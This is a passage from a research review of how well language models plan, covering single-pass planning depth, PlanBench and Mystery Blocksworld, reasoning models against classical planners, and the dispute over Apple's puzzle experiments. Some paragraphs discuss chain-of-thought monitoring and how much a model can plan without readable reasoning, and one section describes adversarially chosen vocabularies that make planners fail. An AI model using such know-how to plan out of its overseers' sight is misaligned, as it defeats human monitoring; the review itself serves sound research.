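In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far models can plan within a single pass. Their task uses a star-shaped network, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections, the centre and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the way to the target. All branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace a whole branch to know which one is right.

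Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of one length only, and gave it no examples of the intermediate steps. They counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a generous standard. A tiny transformer with eight layers reached three steps, and giving it more layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are thousands of times larger, reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt. (Xu and colleagues couldn't train it on the task.)

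Models could carry out longer plans than they could learn to make directly. Models trained on five-step tasks did better than chance on tasks of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Training rewards a model only for naming the correct point, so a method that traces most of the branch and then stops scores no better than guessing. Five steps are apparently few enough for training to find the complete method, and the model can then repeat the same operation a few more times.

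Other evidence suggests that the main difficulty is discovering the method. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass, after training on a mixture of short and long problems. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the route backwards from the target, and these models solved 20-step tasks, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates.

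Xu and colleagues argue that these results support monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of harmful plans, because a model that can't plan far ahead silently has to write its plan down. This is encouraging, but the experiments cover only one artificial task. The success of mixed training also shows that how far a model can plan silently depends on how it is trained, so developers could extend this ability without meaning to.

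### Training on short plans

Models that write whole plans also do worse when the plans must be longer than those in their training data. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, trained Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model, on 4,000 tasks from each of eight planning domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. On average, 99.3% of its plans were valid on new tasks of the same length, but only 34.8% were valid on tasks that needed 17 to 32 actions. In Blocksworld, the share fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. The model produced no valid plans in two domains that it hadn't seen in training, or in obfuscated versions of two that it had.

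Huang and colleagues describe Blocksworld as NP-hard, but they accepted any valid plan, so computational hardness can't explain the drop. In another domain, Childsnack, the model has to make sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies. It handled the allergies well even in longer tasks, but it often left some children out of the plan. It had learned the individual rules but not to continue until everyone had eaten.

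One variant of the model restated the goal and estimated the number of remaining actions before each action, but its success rate on longer tasks was only 12.1%, compared with 35.0% for a similarly trained model without these notes. The estimates tended to stay within the range of plan lengths from training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples, raised the success rate on longer tasks from 34.8% to 41.5%, though the training included a tenth of the long test tasks. The model also produced valid plans in the unseen domains 12.5% of the time on average. These experiments used a small model and fairly brief training, so we can't infer from them how well a large reasoning model generalises.

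The content of the steps seems to matter a lot. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small transformers to carry out single steps of a known method, such as the table strategy for Blocksworld. A surrounding program ran the network in a loop and showed it only the text needed for the current step. This system solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld tasks. However, the training data included tasks of every size tested, and Futuhi and Sturtevant supplied the method themselves. The result shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a planning method reliably, but gives little evidence about whether it would find one.

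### A claimed limit on plan length

Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, goes further and claims a mathematical limit on the length of plans that a transformer can reliably produce. For a model with $L$ layers and lists of $d$ numbers, in a domain with $s$ states and $a$ actions, the limit is

$$\ell^* = O\left(\frac{L^2 \log d}{\log s + \log a}\right)$$

In Guo's formula, each layer can pass on only about $\log d$ bits of information in sequence, and each planning step uses $\log s + \log a$ bits to identify the current state and the chosen action. Dividing the total across all layers by the number of bits each step uses gives the longest possible plan. For Blocksworld with four blocks and a 32-layer model, Guo calculates a limit of 89 steps. The longest plans observed were only 1.4 to 1.8 steps, about a fiftieth of that limit. Guo lists five possible causes, which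 explain about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and concludes that the formula is a qualitative guide rather than a way to predict numbers.

The figure of 89 is doubtful even as a theoretical limit, because the $O$ in the formula leaves out an unknown constant factor. If that factor were 1, the limit would be about 1,260 steps.

The proof also assumes a very short chain of thought, with at most $d^*/L$ written steps, where $d^*$ is the depth at which Guo expects reasoning to break down. The thesis reports a $d^*$ of about 27 for a model with $L = 32$ layers, which would allow less than one written step. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Language models have also produced valid plans of more than a thousand steps, as the next section describes.

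A conference paper with the same title is more cautious. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked twelve models to rearrange lists by swapping neighbouring items. Accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution needed between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. To explain this, they assume the chance of an error grows with every step. For GPT-4o, the chance starts at about 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, which gives about a 50% chance of completing 22 steps without an error.

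Guo and colleagues chose these numbers to fit the accuracy data, so the formula's close fit isn't independent evidence for the theory. They attribute the growing error rate to attention becoming less focused as the text gets longer. But the measured loss of focus accounts for only about 11% of the growth, and they didn't measure the other suspected cause. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and note that those models' true limits may be higher. The results are useful evidence that errors accumulate over long solutions, but they don't establish a permanent limit for transformers.

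### Which limits apply to reasoning models

The TC⁰ limit applies to each token a reasoning model writes, but the model can get around it by writing more tokens. The negative results on plan checking and the ceiling of seven or eight steps concern answers given without written steps. They would matter for a reasoning model mainly if it had to answer immediately or tried to plan without showing the planning in its text.

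The limit to problems in P applies to models that write a polynomial number of steps. In practice, though, a reasoning model is more likely to fail because it fills its fixed-length context window or makes a mistake. The theorems about what transformers can express assume ideal weights, so they don't show how often a trained model makes mistakes.

How much a model can do between written steps also depends on its architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by the longest chain of operations a model can perform without producing readable text. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the length of this chain grows only logarithmically with context length in standard models, but linearly in recurrent models, which carry hidden information from one token to the next.

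*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a depth of at most 21,235 operations for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a standard transformer. DiffusionGemma, a related model, produces text by repeatedly revising a block of tokens. Its limit is 608,016 operations if people can't interpret the intermediate versions, or 23,571 if they can. These are upper limits on elementary operations, and a single planning step may take many of them. But a model like DiffusionGemma might be able to make much longer plans than a standard transformer before any of its reasoning appears as readable text.

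## Tests on planning-competition problems from 2022 to 2026

Researchers have tested how often trained models produce valid plans by giving them the kinds of tasks that classical planners solve in competitions and checking the answers with the same validators. In the earliest tests, models failed nearly every task, even though no task had more than five blocks. By May 2026, one model had solved more tasks than two strong classical planners did, on a test set that included tasks with up to 477 blocks.

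### PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, which the group has used to test new models since 2022. They take tasks written in PDDL and use templates to translate each fact and action into English. A prompt explains the rules of the domain, usually gives one solved example, and then describes a new task. The model replies with one action per line, a program converts the reply back into PDDL, and VAL checks the plan. PlanBench also tests whether models can do other tasks, such as verifying a plan, predicting the state after a series of actions, and replanning after an unexpected change. It has about 26,250 prompts, from Blocksworld and from Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

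The group has repeated its tests on new models, mainly using 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans have 2 to 16 actions. Five blocks can stand on a table in only 501 arrangements, so a computer can search all of them instantly. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 tasks, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions solved 41, and GPT-4 solved 206. For an earlier version of the study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave Blocksworld tasks to 50 people, most of whom produced valid plans.

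Changing the prompt didn't help GPT-4 much. It solved 210 tasks without a solved example, and 214 when the prompt included a solved example showing the state before and after every action and asked GPT-4 to write out the states in the same way. It solved only 75 when the tasks were written in PDDL instead of English. GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600 test tasks, even after further training on solved Blocksworld tasks from a set of 1,000.

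Valmeekam and colleagues also judged GPT-4's plans under more forgiving rules. They ignored the delete lists, so that no action could undo what an earlier one had achieved, then the preconditions, so that any action was possible at any time, and then both. Many plans still failed to reach the goal. GPT-4's failures on these tasks therefore weren't due only to prompt wording or an occasional illegal move.

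GPT-4 did best when the prompt already contained a usable answer. In one test, the example had the same starting state as the new task, and its goal included the new goal, so GPT-4 could have copied the example's plan. It succeeded in 522 of 600 cases. When it had to predict the state that a series of actions would produce, it succeeded in only 191.

### Mystery Blocksworld and approximate retrieval

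In the misleading version of the test, called Mystery Blocksworld, the rules are the same but the vocabulary is strange:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block | attack an object |
| put down a block | succumb an object |
| stack a block on another | overcome an object from another |
| unstack a block from another | feast an object from another |
| the block is clear | province |
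| the block is on the table | planet |
| the arm is empty | harmony |
| the arm is holding the block | pain |
| one block is on another | one object craves another |

For example, the model can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of that object and "harmony" is true in general. Attacking makes "pain" true of the object and the other three facts false. GPT-4 solved 206 tasks with the original names, 26 with these names, and 12 with random strings as names.

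Kambhampati and his co-authors concluded that models like GPT-4 plan by "approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce text resembling plans in their training data rather than working out what the actions do and searching for a sequence that reaches the goal. On this view, the resulting plans are sometimes valid because Blocksworld appears so often in the training data. If GPT-4 had been reasoning from the stated rules, changing the names should have affected its results much less.

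Other results fit this explanation. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the solved example in the prompt with a different one, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 failed on many tasks it had solved before. GPT-4 did not do consistently better on tasks with shorter solutions, although shorter solutions are easier to find by search.

The retrieval argument also explains why language models could seem good at planning weddings or writing recipes while failing at problems with five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish between knowing which actions are available and putting them in an order that works. Language models contain a lot of information about possible actions, and in many everyday plans the order hardly matters or readers overlook gaps.

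But the drop could also mean that GPT-4 had a general method and lost track of the unfamiliar words. Misleading associations can't be the main problem, because GPT-4 did even worse with random strings. Kambhampati's group then added a dictionary to the prompt that translated the Mystery terms back into ordinary ones, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks. Since language models translate well, the group had expected a much larger improvement if GPT-4 could combine reasoning steps. This is good evidence that GPT-4 couldn't reliably translate and plan in the same answer. The test doesn't show whether a model would also fail if it first wrote out a translation and then worked through the plan at length.

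### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for "large reasoning model". They compared it with Fast Downward, the planning system on which LAMA runs. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks each system solved, including earlier results for older models.

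| System | Blocksworld | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

(GPT-3 and GPT-4 saw one solved example in these trials. Llama and o1-preview saw none.)

Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, had the best score on ordinary Blocksworld of any model without reasoning training, but its score fell to almost zero after renaming. The gains before o1 were therefore little evidence that models could plan in unfamiliar terms. o1-preview also did worse after renaming, but it still solved 224 tasks with random names. That is far too many to explain as remembered answers, especially since the group had generated new random strings for this test.

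Valmeekam and colleagues describe o1 as an approximate reasoner, unlike earlier language models, which they call approximate retrievers. They guess that reinforcement learning taught o1 to choose useful reasoning steps. The claim that language models can't plan thus became a claim about models without this training. This distinction fits the theoretical results on written steps, although one could object that it revises the claim after the fact.

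The improvement didn't extend far beyond five blocks. o1-preview solved 26 of 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions. Most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks would have solved all 110. However, the model's hidden reasoning stopped getting longer as the tasks got harder, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the preview version. If so, the cap may have caused some of the failures.

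The researchers also changed the goals of 100 tasks to make them impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. For most of the rest, it returned an empty plan without explanation. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible tasks, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Recognizing impossible tasks matters for uses such as network security, where an analyst may want to know that no sequence of steps would let an attacker in.

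o1-preview was also expensive. It took 40 seconds on average for an ordinary task and 111 seconds for one with random names, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. A hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Kambhampati's group argued that a cheaper model paired with a planner or a plan checker would be a better choice, since its answers would come with a guarantee.

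In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine language models on 93 tasks from five competition domains. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, with ten minutes per task, failed on only two tasks. The models did well at moving blocks and running an elevator, but poorly in Barman, where a robot mixes drinks with a limited number of hands and clean glasses, and in Tidybot, where robots tidy a cluttered room.

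The tasks in this test came from past competitions and had been public for years, so models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores. Goebel and Zips suspected this in the elevator domain, where even models without reasoning training did well. Some scores may also have been too low, because two Gemini models sometimes reached their output limit before writing a plan. The test required a written justification for each action, which made answers longer.

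### Frontier models against LAMA and Scorpion Maidu

Corrêa and colleagues avoided some of these problems and set much larger tasks. They chose eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, in the same size range as the competition's tasks. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it had to write out the whole plan. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

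In the May 2026 version of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, a planner entered in the 2023 competition, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA solved 204. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none.

The next table compares LAMA with three models from 2025. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for problems with ordinary names and the second is for problems with random strings as names. LAMA has only one number because renaming doesn't affect it.

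| Domain (45 tasks each) | Largest task | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 / 12 | 21 / 28 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack | 284 children | 18 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 25 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 / 28 | 23 / 9 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 5 |
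| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 / 7 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 39 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 / 21 | 22 / 27 | 16 / 9 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 / 152 | 155 / 146 | 157 / 93 |

GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 actions and was for a task in Miconic, in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors. Plans this long require very low error rates. If a model had a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each action, more than four out of five plans of this length would fail.

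GPT-5 may not have needed much search to find the 1,729-action plan. An elevator can serve passengers one at a time with at most four actions each: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. That makes at most 1,880 actions for 470 passengers. The plan is strong evidence that GPT-5 can follow a method accurately for a very long time, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems that have no obvious method.

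### What the totals hide

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks in total, but they solved different tasks. In Childsnack and Spanner, GPT-5 solved 83 tasks and LAMA 33. In the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 122. With a different choice of domains, either could have been well ahead.

In the Spanner domain, a classical planner can fail at a task that looks easy. A worker walks down a corridor to a gate, collecting spanners on the way to tighten the nuts there. The worker can't walk back, and each spanner works only once, so the solution is to pick up every spanner. But LAMA's heuristic ignores delete lists, which means it counts a used spanner as still usable and one spanner as enough for all the nuts. It therefore gives the planner little guidance to collect the others, and the worker can reach the gate with too few. LAMA's longest plan in this domain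 had only 21 actions, whereas GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks. Childsnack also has a simple solution, which is to make suitable sandwiches for the children with allergies first and then feed everyone else.

Models don't always beat classical planners in domains where such a routine exists. Miconic has a very simple one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36 of the 45 tasks, while every classical planner solved them all. Rovers is one of the domains that Helmert found easy when any valid plan will do, but GPT-5 solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA. A rover has to find a route, calibrate its camera, take pictures from places where the target is visible, and send back the data. The models' trouble in these two domains may come mostly from keeping track of many details over a long plan. Sokoban is different because wrong moves can trap a box permanently and no simple routine is known. GPT-5 solved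 15 tasks there and LAMA solved 21.

The limits on time and memory also affect the comparison. Before it searches, LAMA uses the general descriptions of actions to list every concrete action. With 477 blocks, there are more than 450,000 ways to stack one block on another or unstack it. A planner can run out of memory or time on such a task even though its method would eventually work. GPT-5 can write its plan without making such a list. The planners would probably have solved more tasks with more memory or time, and the models might have solved more with several attempts at each task.

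The models used far more hardware than the planners. Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA on a single processor core. They estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory, more than a hundred times the memory the planners had. Google and OpenAI don't publish the requirements of their models. The experiments cost about $100 for GPT-5, or less than 30 cents a task, and $9 for DeepSeek R1. In 2024, o1-preview cost 42 cents a task on problems with at most five blocks. The price is now low enough for many uses, though a planner still needs orders of magnitude less computing.

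These tasks come from the competition's learning track, where planners can train on each domain in advance. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu have no such training. A language model's training data probably includes a good deal about Blocksworld and Sokoban, so for tasks with ordinary names, a planner that had learned from examples might be a fairer comparison.

The test also counted any valid plan, however long, so a plan that moved passengers one at a time got the same credit as one that grouped them. The results therefore don't show how well Gemini 3.1 Pro would do at finding the shortest plans.

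*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) proposed guidelines for comparisons like this one. Corrêa and colleagues followed them by using a sound validator, generating new tasks, and comparing the models with a strong planner. A later version, *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), also asks researchers to report everything a system used, including time, memory, model calls and retries. It warns against drawing conclusions about planning in general from domains like Blocksworld, where a simple policy solves every task without search.

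Some researchers object that contamination can't be avoided entirely, because models train on so much of the internet, and that harder, more realistic tests would be more useful. Katz and colleagues reply that such tests often measure several abilities at once. If an agent fails to book a trip, for example, it may have misread a web page, forgotten a constraint or planned badly, and we can't tell which from the score. They prefer newly generated tasks with exact rules, a range of sizes and a reliable checker.

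By these standards, the study by Corrêa and colleagues is good evidence that frontier models can produce long, valid plans for new tasks. It doesn't establish that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better planner than Scorpion Maidu, because Gemini's lead is 11 tasks out of 360, with one attempt per task, and could disappear with other domains or limits.

### Disguised domains and adversarial names

A model may have learned how to solve a domain from its training data even if the particular task is new, so Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 245 to 231, close to Scorpion Maidu's 234. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks than before, and DeepSeek R1 about two fifths fewer.

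Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall with random names than with ordinary ones, and in four of the eight domains it solved more. In Blocksworld, it solved 21 tasks with ordinary names and 28 with random ones. Each task had only one attempt, so some of this may be chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model mainly retrieves plans by their wording. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the tasks with random names, so it seems to have compensated for the missing clues by reasoning more.

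However, Corrêa and colleagues report that a model recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use what it has learned about moving blocks, so the test doesn't fully measure planning in an unfamiliar domain.

Recognition can explain only part of the result. With the names gone, the model has to identify a domain from how its preconditions and effects fit together. GPT-4 apparently couldn't use that structure even with a dictionary. The model must then solve a new task and write hundreds of random strings in the right places. The four domains also contain only 180 tasks, so at least 51 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 solutions came from the other four. A better test would use unpublished domains invented for the purpose.

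Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names that would most hurt planning instead of choosing names at random. They trained a small language model to propose new vocabularies and rewarded it when a larger model failed to plan with them. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. They tested these vocabularies on DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, in Blocksworld and two simple grid worlds. In one grid world, Unlock, an agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

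| Share of tasks solved in one attempt | Ordinary names | Random English words | Adversarial names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1, Unlock | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93% | 57% | 16% |

The small model had never trained against o4-mini, so the names exploit a weakness that different models share.

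Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek R1 to work out what each strange name meant before doing anything else. R1 got most of the names right, and when the researchers rewrote the tasks with its translations, it solved them at a high rate. So R1 had the knowledge and planning ability these tasks required, but often failed when it had to interpret the names and plan at the same time. Feedback also helped. R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld tasks with adversarial names when a checker pointed out errors and let it try again, up to three rounds in all.

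In the other grid world, where an agent has to reach a particular object, R1's reasoning also contained fewer words and phrases that signal self-correction, such as "wait". The average fell from 61 with ordinary names to about four with the adversarial vocabularies that caused the most failures. Perhaps these names made errors harder to notice, although the pattern was much weaker in Blocksworld.

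This weakness is real, but it is little evidence of how well models plan with ordinary names. People who write software and instructions usually choose names that help the reader. The weakness matters more where someone wants an agent to fail, or where an agent works with a system full of opaque codes. Obadinma and Zhu also didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had handled random strings well.

### Hidden rules, impossible goals and untested models

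In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues compared writing a complete plan with acting step by step. They described 50 tasks in plain English and used a hidden PDDL version only to check each action. Two of the five domains were new, and ten of the tasks had no solution. They tested four models with six ways of prompting and three agent designs, in 1,800 runs.

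The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write the whole plan in advance. When agents acted one step at a time, the best solved only 40%. Most of the failed step-by-step runs ended because the agent tried an impossible action, which stopped the run at once. Agents could look at the current state whenever they liked, but they mostly acted without checking it. Acting step by step should have been at least as easy as planning in advance, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues allowed enough steps for an agent to read the description, write a complete plan and then carry it out.

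Strict rules like these suit a robot that could break something, but many computer systems return an error message and let the agent continue. The same agents may therefore succeed more than 40% of the time on such systems.

Asking a model to explore several possible plans, or to criticise and revise its own, brought no clear benefit over a direct request and used 5 to 22 times as many tokens. Success depended more on the choice of model than on anything built around it. The models recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of runs, even less often than o1-preview did in 2024. They included older and smaller models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so we can't conclude from these figures whether the best current models still have this problem.

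No one seems to have published a repeat of the 360-task comparison with models released after May 2026, and Kambhampati's group does not seem to have replied to the Gemini 3.1 Pro result. Other planning researchers still criticize asking a model for a plan in one go. Katz, Kokel and colleagues call this approach inherently unsound and incomplete in their 2026 conference paper, *Planning in the LLM Era*. That is still true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. When a classical planner runs out of time, it returns no plan, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones until someone checks it.

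## Puzzle experiments and the dispute over whether the failures are real

Competition tasks differ in many ways, so it is seldom clear why a model failed one of them. Puzzles that grow one piece at a time allow a cleaner experiment, because the rules stay the same while the solution gets longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four such puzzles. They report that every model's success rate fell to zero once a puzzle was large enough, and they conclude that the models face a fundamental limit. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and within days critics replied that the test itself caused most of the failures.

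### Four puzzles of adjustable size

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ discs to another peg, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents over a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 crossings for three pairs |
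| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, alternating between them | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

The boat in River Crossing holds two people when there are up to three pairs, and three people when there are more pairs. Blocks World is a variant of Blocksworld with only three stacks, so the solver can't spread all the blocks out on the table.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without a long chain of thought. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek R1 against DeepSeek V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. No model had tools. A simulator carried out the listed moves one by one, and an answer counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

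On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, neither kind solved any. Claude with thinking almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but hardly ever solved it with eight or more discs.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed. They then wrote less, although most of their answers were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models can't make good use of extra computation on hard problems.

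The models failed at about the same number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt included the standard recursive procedure, which moves a stack by first moving the smaller stack on top of it. Shojaee and colleagues had expected the procedure to help, since following a procedure should take much less computation than discovering one.

They report the same result for Checker Jumping, but it means less there because the procedure in that prompt tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, and writing out the search could take far more steps than the solution.

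### Output limits and unfinished answers

A complete solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that is five times as many tokens as the models were allowed to write. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely with Claude Opus, argued that limits on answer length explain the apparent collapse.

By Lawsen's own count, however, the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens for eight discs and about 41,000 for 12, both within the token limit. An earlier version of the comment put the maximum at about seven discs, close to where the models actually fail, because Lawsen had assumed that they repeat the whole list of moves after each step. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that they don't.

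In his revised argument, Lawsen claims that the models choose to stop. In a replication that a Twitter user posted, a model wrote that the pattern continues, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A program that checks only the list of moves can't distinguish a model that chooses to stop from one that can't continue.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make mistakes long before they run out of tokens. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically comes around move 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. If a model had only stopped early, all the moves it listed would be correct.

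*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and giving it the resulting position before each new request. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble with as few as four discs, and often moved discs back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

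Output length can't explain these failures. But the staged version may be harder in one respect, because a model given a half-finished position has to work out which step the procedure has reached before it can continue.

The token limit accounts for the failures with 13 or more discs, and voluntary abbreviation probably accounts for some of the others. Abbreviation may also partly explain why models wrote less on larger puzzles. But neither explains why they made wrong moves with eight discs.

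### River crossings with no solution

River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested these sizes and counted every answer as a failure. After Lawsen pointed this out, they dropped the impossible instances from their revised paper.

Lawsen adds that models scored zero when they correctly recognised that a puzzle was unsolvable, but gives no examples of a model doing so. The Blocksworld tests in the previous section suggest that this would have been uncommon, as o1-preview recognised only 27 of 100 impossible tasks.

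The impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures, because the models already did badly with three pairs. That version takes only 11 crossings, yet Claude could make its first error as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues also published part of Claude's reasoning on a puzzle with two pairs, which takes only five crossings, so a limit on output length can't explain the errors in it. Claude rejected several legal moves because it wrongly thought they broke the rule about agents. It then chose a plan that leaves an actor with the other actor's agent, and said the plan was correct.

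Other models did better. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings.

The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because one pair can ferry the others across, taking one pair at a time and returning for the next. Everyone stays with their own agent throughout, so the solver can repeat the same two crossings until everyone is over. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has no such routine. Its solution is short but hard to find, because very few sequences of crossings work. Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on this puzzle.

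### Prompts that ask for the shortest plan

Apple originally prompted models to find the shortest sequence of moves in Blocks World, but its simulator accepted any valid sequence. Lawsen objects that a model that followed the instructions would have been solving a harder problem than the one Apple scored. In ordinary Blocksworld, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, while finding a valid plan of any length is easy.

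Shojaee and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, although a later version of the prompt leaves out the word "minimum". The objection is fair but applies to little of the data. In the Tower of Hanoi, the standard method gives the shortest solution. The Checker Jumping prompt also required the shortest solution, but every solution has the same length because no checker can move backwards and each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes exactly one jump. The River Crossing prompt required only a plan for getting the group across.

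The effect may have been small even in Blocks World, because Apple's tasks all followed one regular pattern. A model might still waste effort checking whether its plan was the shortest, and nobody has measured how much this lowered the scores.

### Programs instead of lists of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials and gives no exact success rates.

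This is good evidence that the models know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The failures at eight discs are hard to explain as failures to find a method, because the same kind of model can write out one that works for any number of discs. But the recursive program appears in many programming textbooks, so a model can reproduce it from memory. Its success doesn't show that it could invent a method for an unfamiliar puzzle, and doesn't explain the failures in River Crossing.

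Apple defends excluding tools on the grounds that the experiments were meant to measure what a model can do by itself. If the model can run code, the computer carries out the moves, and the test no longer shows whether the model can follow a long procedure reliably. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of newly generated problem, from arithmetic to sudoku. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the same family. *BeyondBench* also avoids the output problem by making puzzles smaller when their solutions might not fit.

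A test without tools is better for studying the model's own reasoning. To estimate what a deployed agent could do, it makes more sense to allow the tools that the agent would have, and many agents can run code.

### How small errors add up

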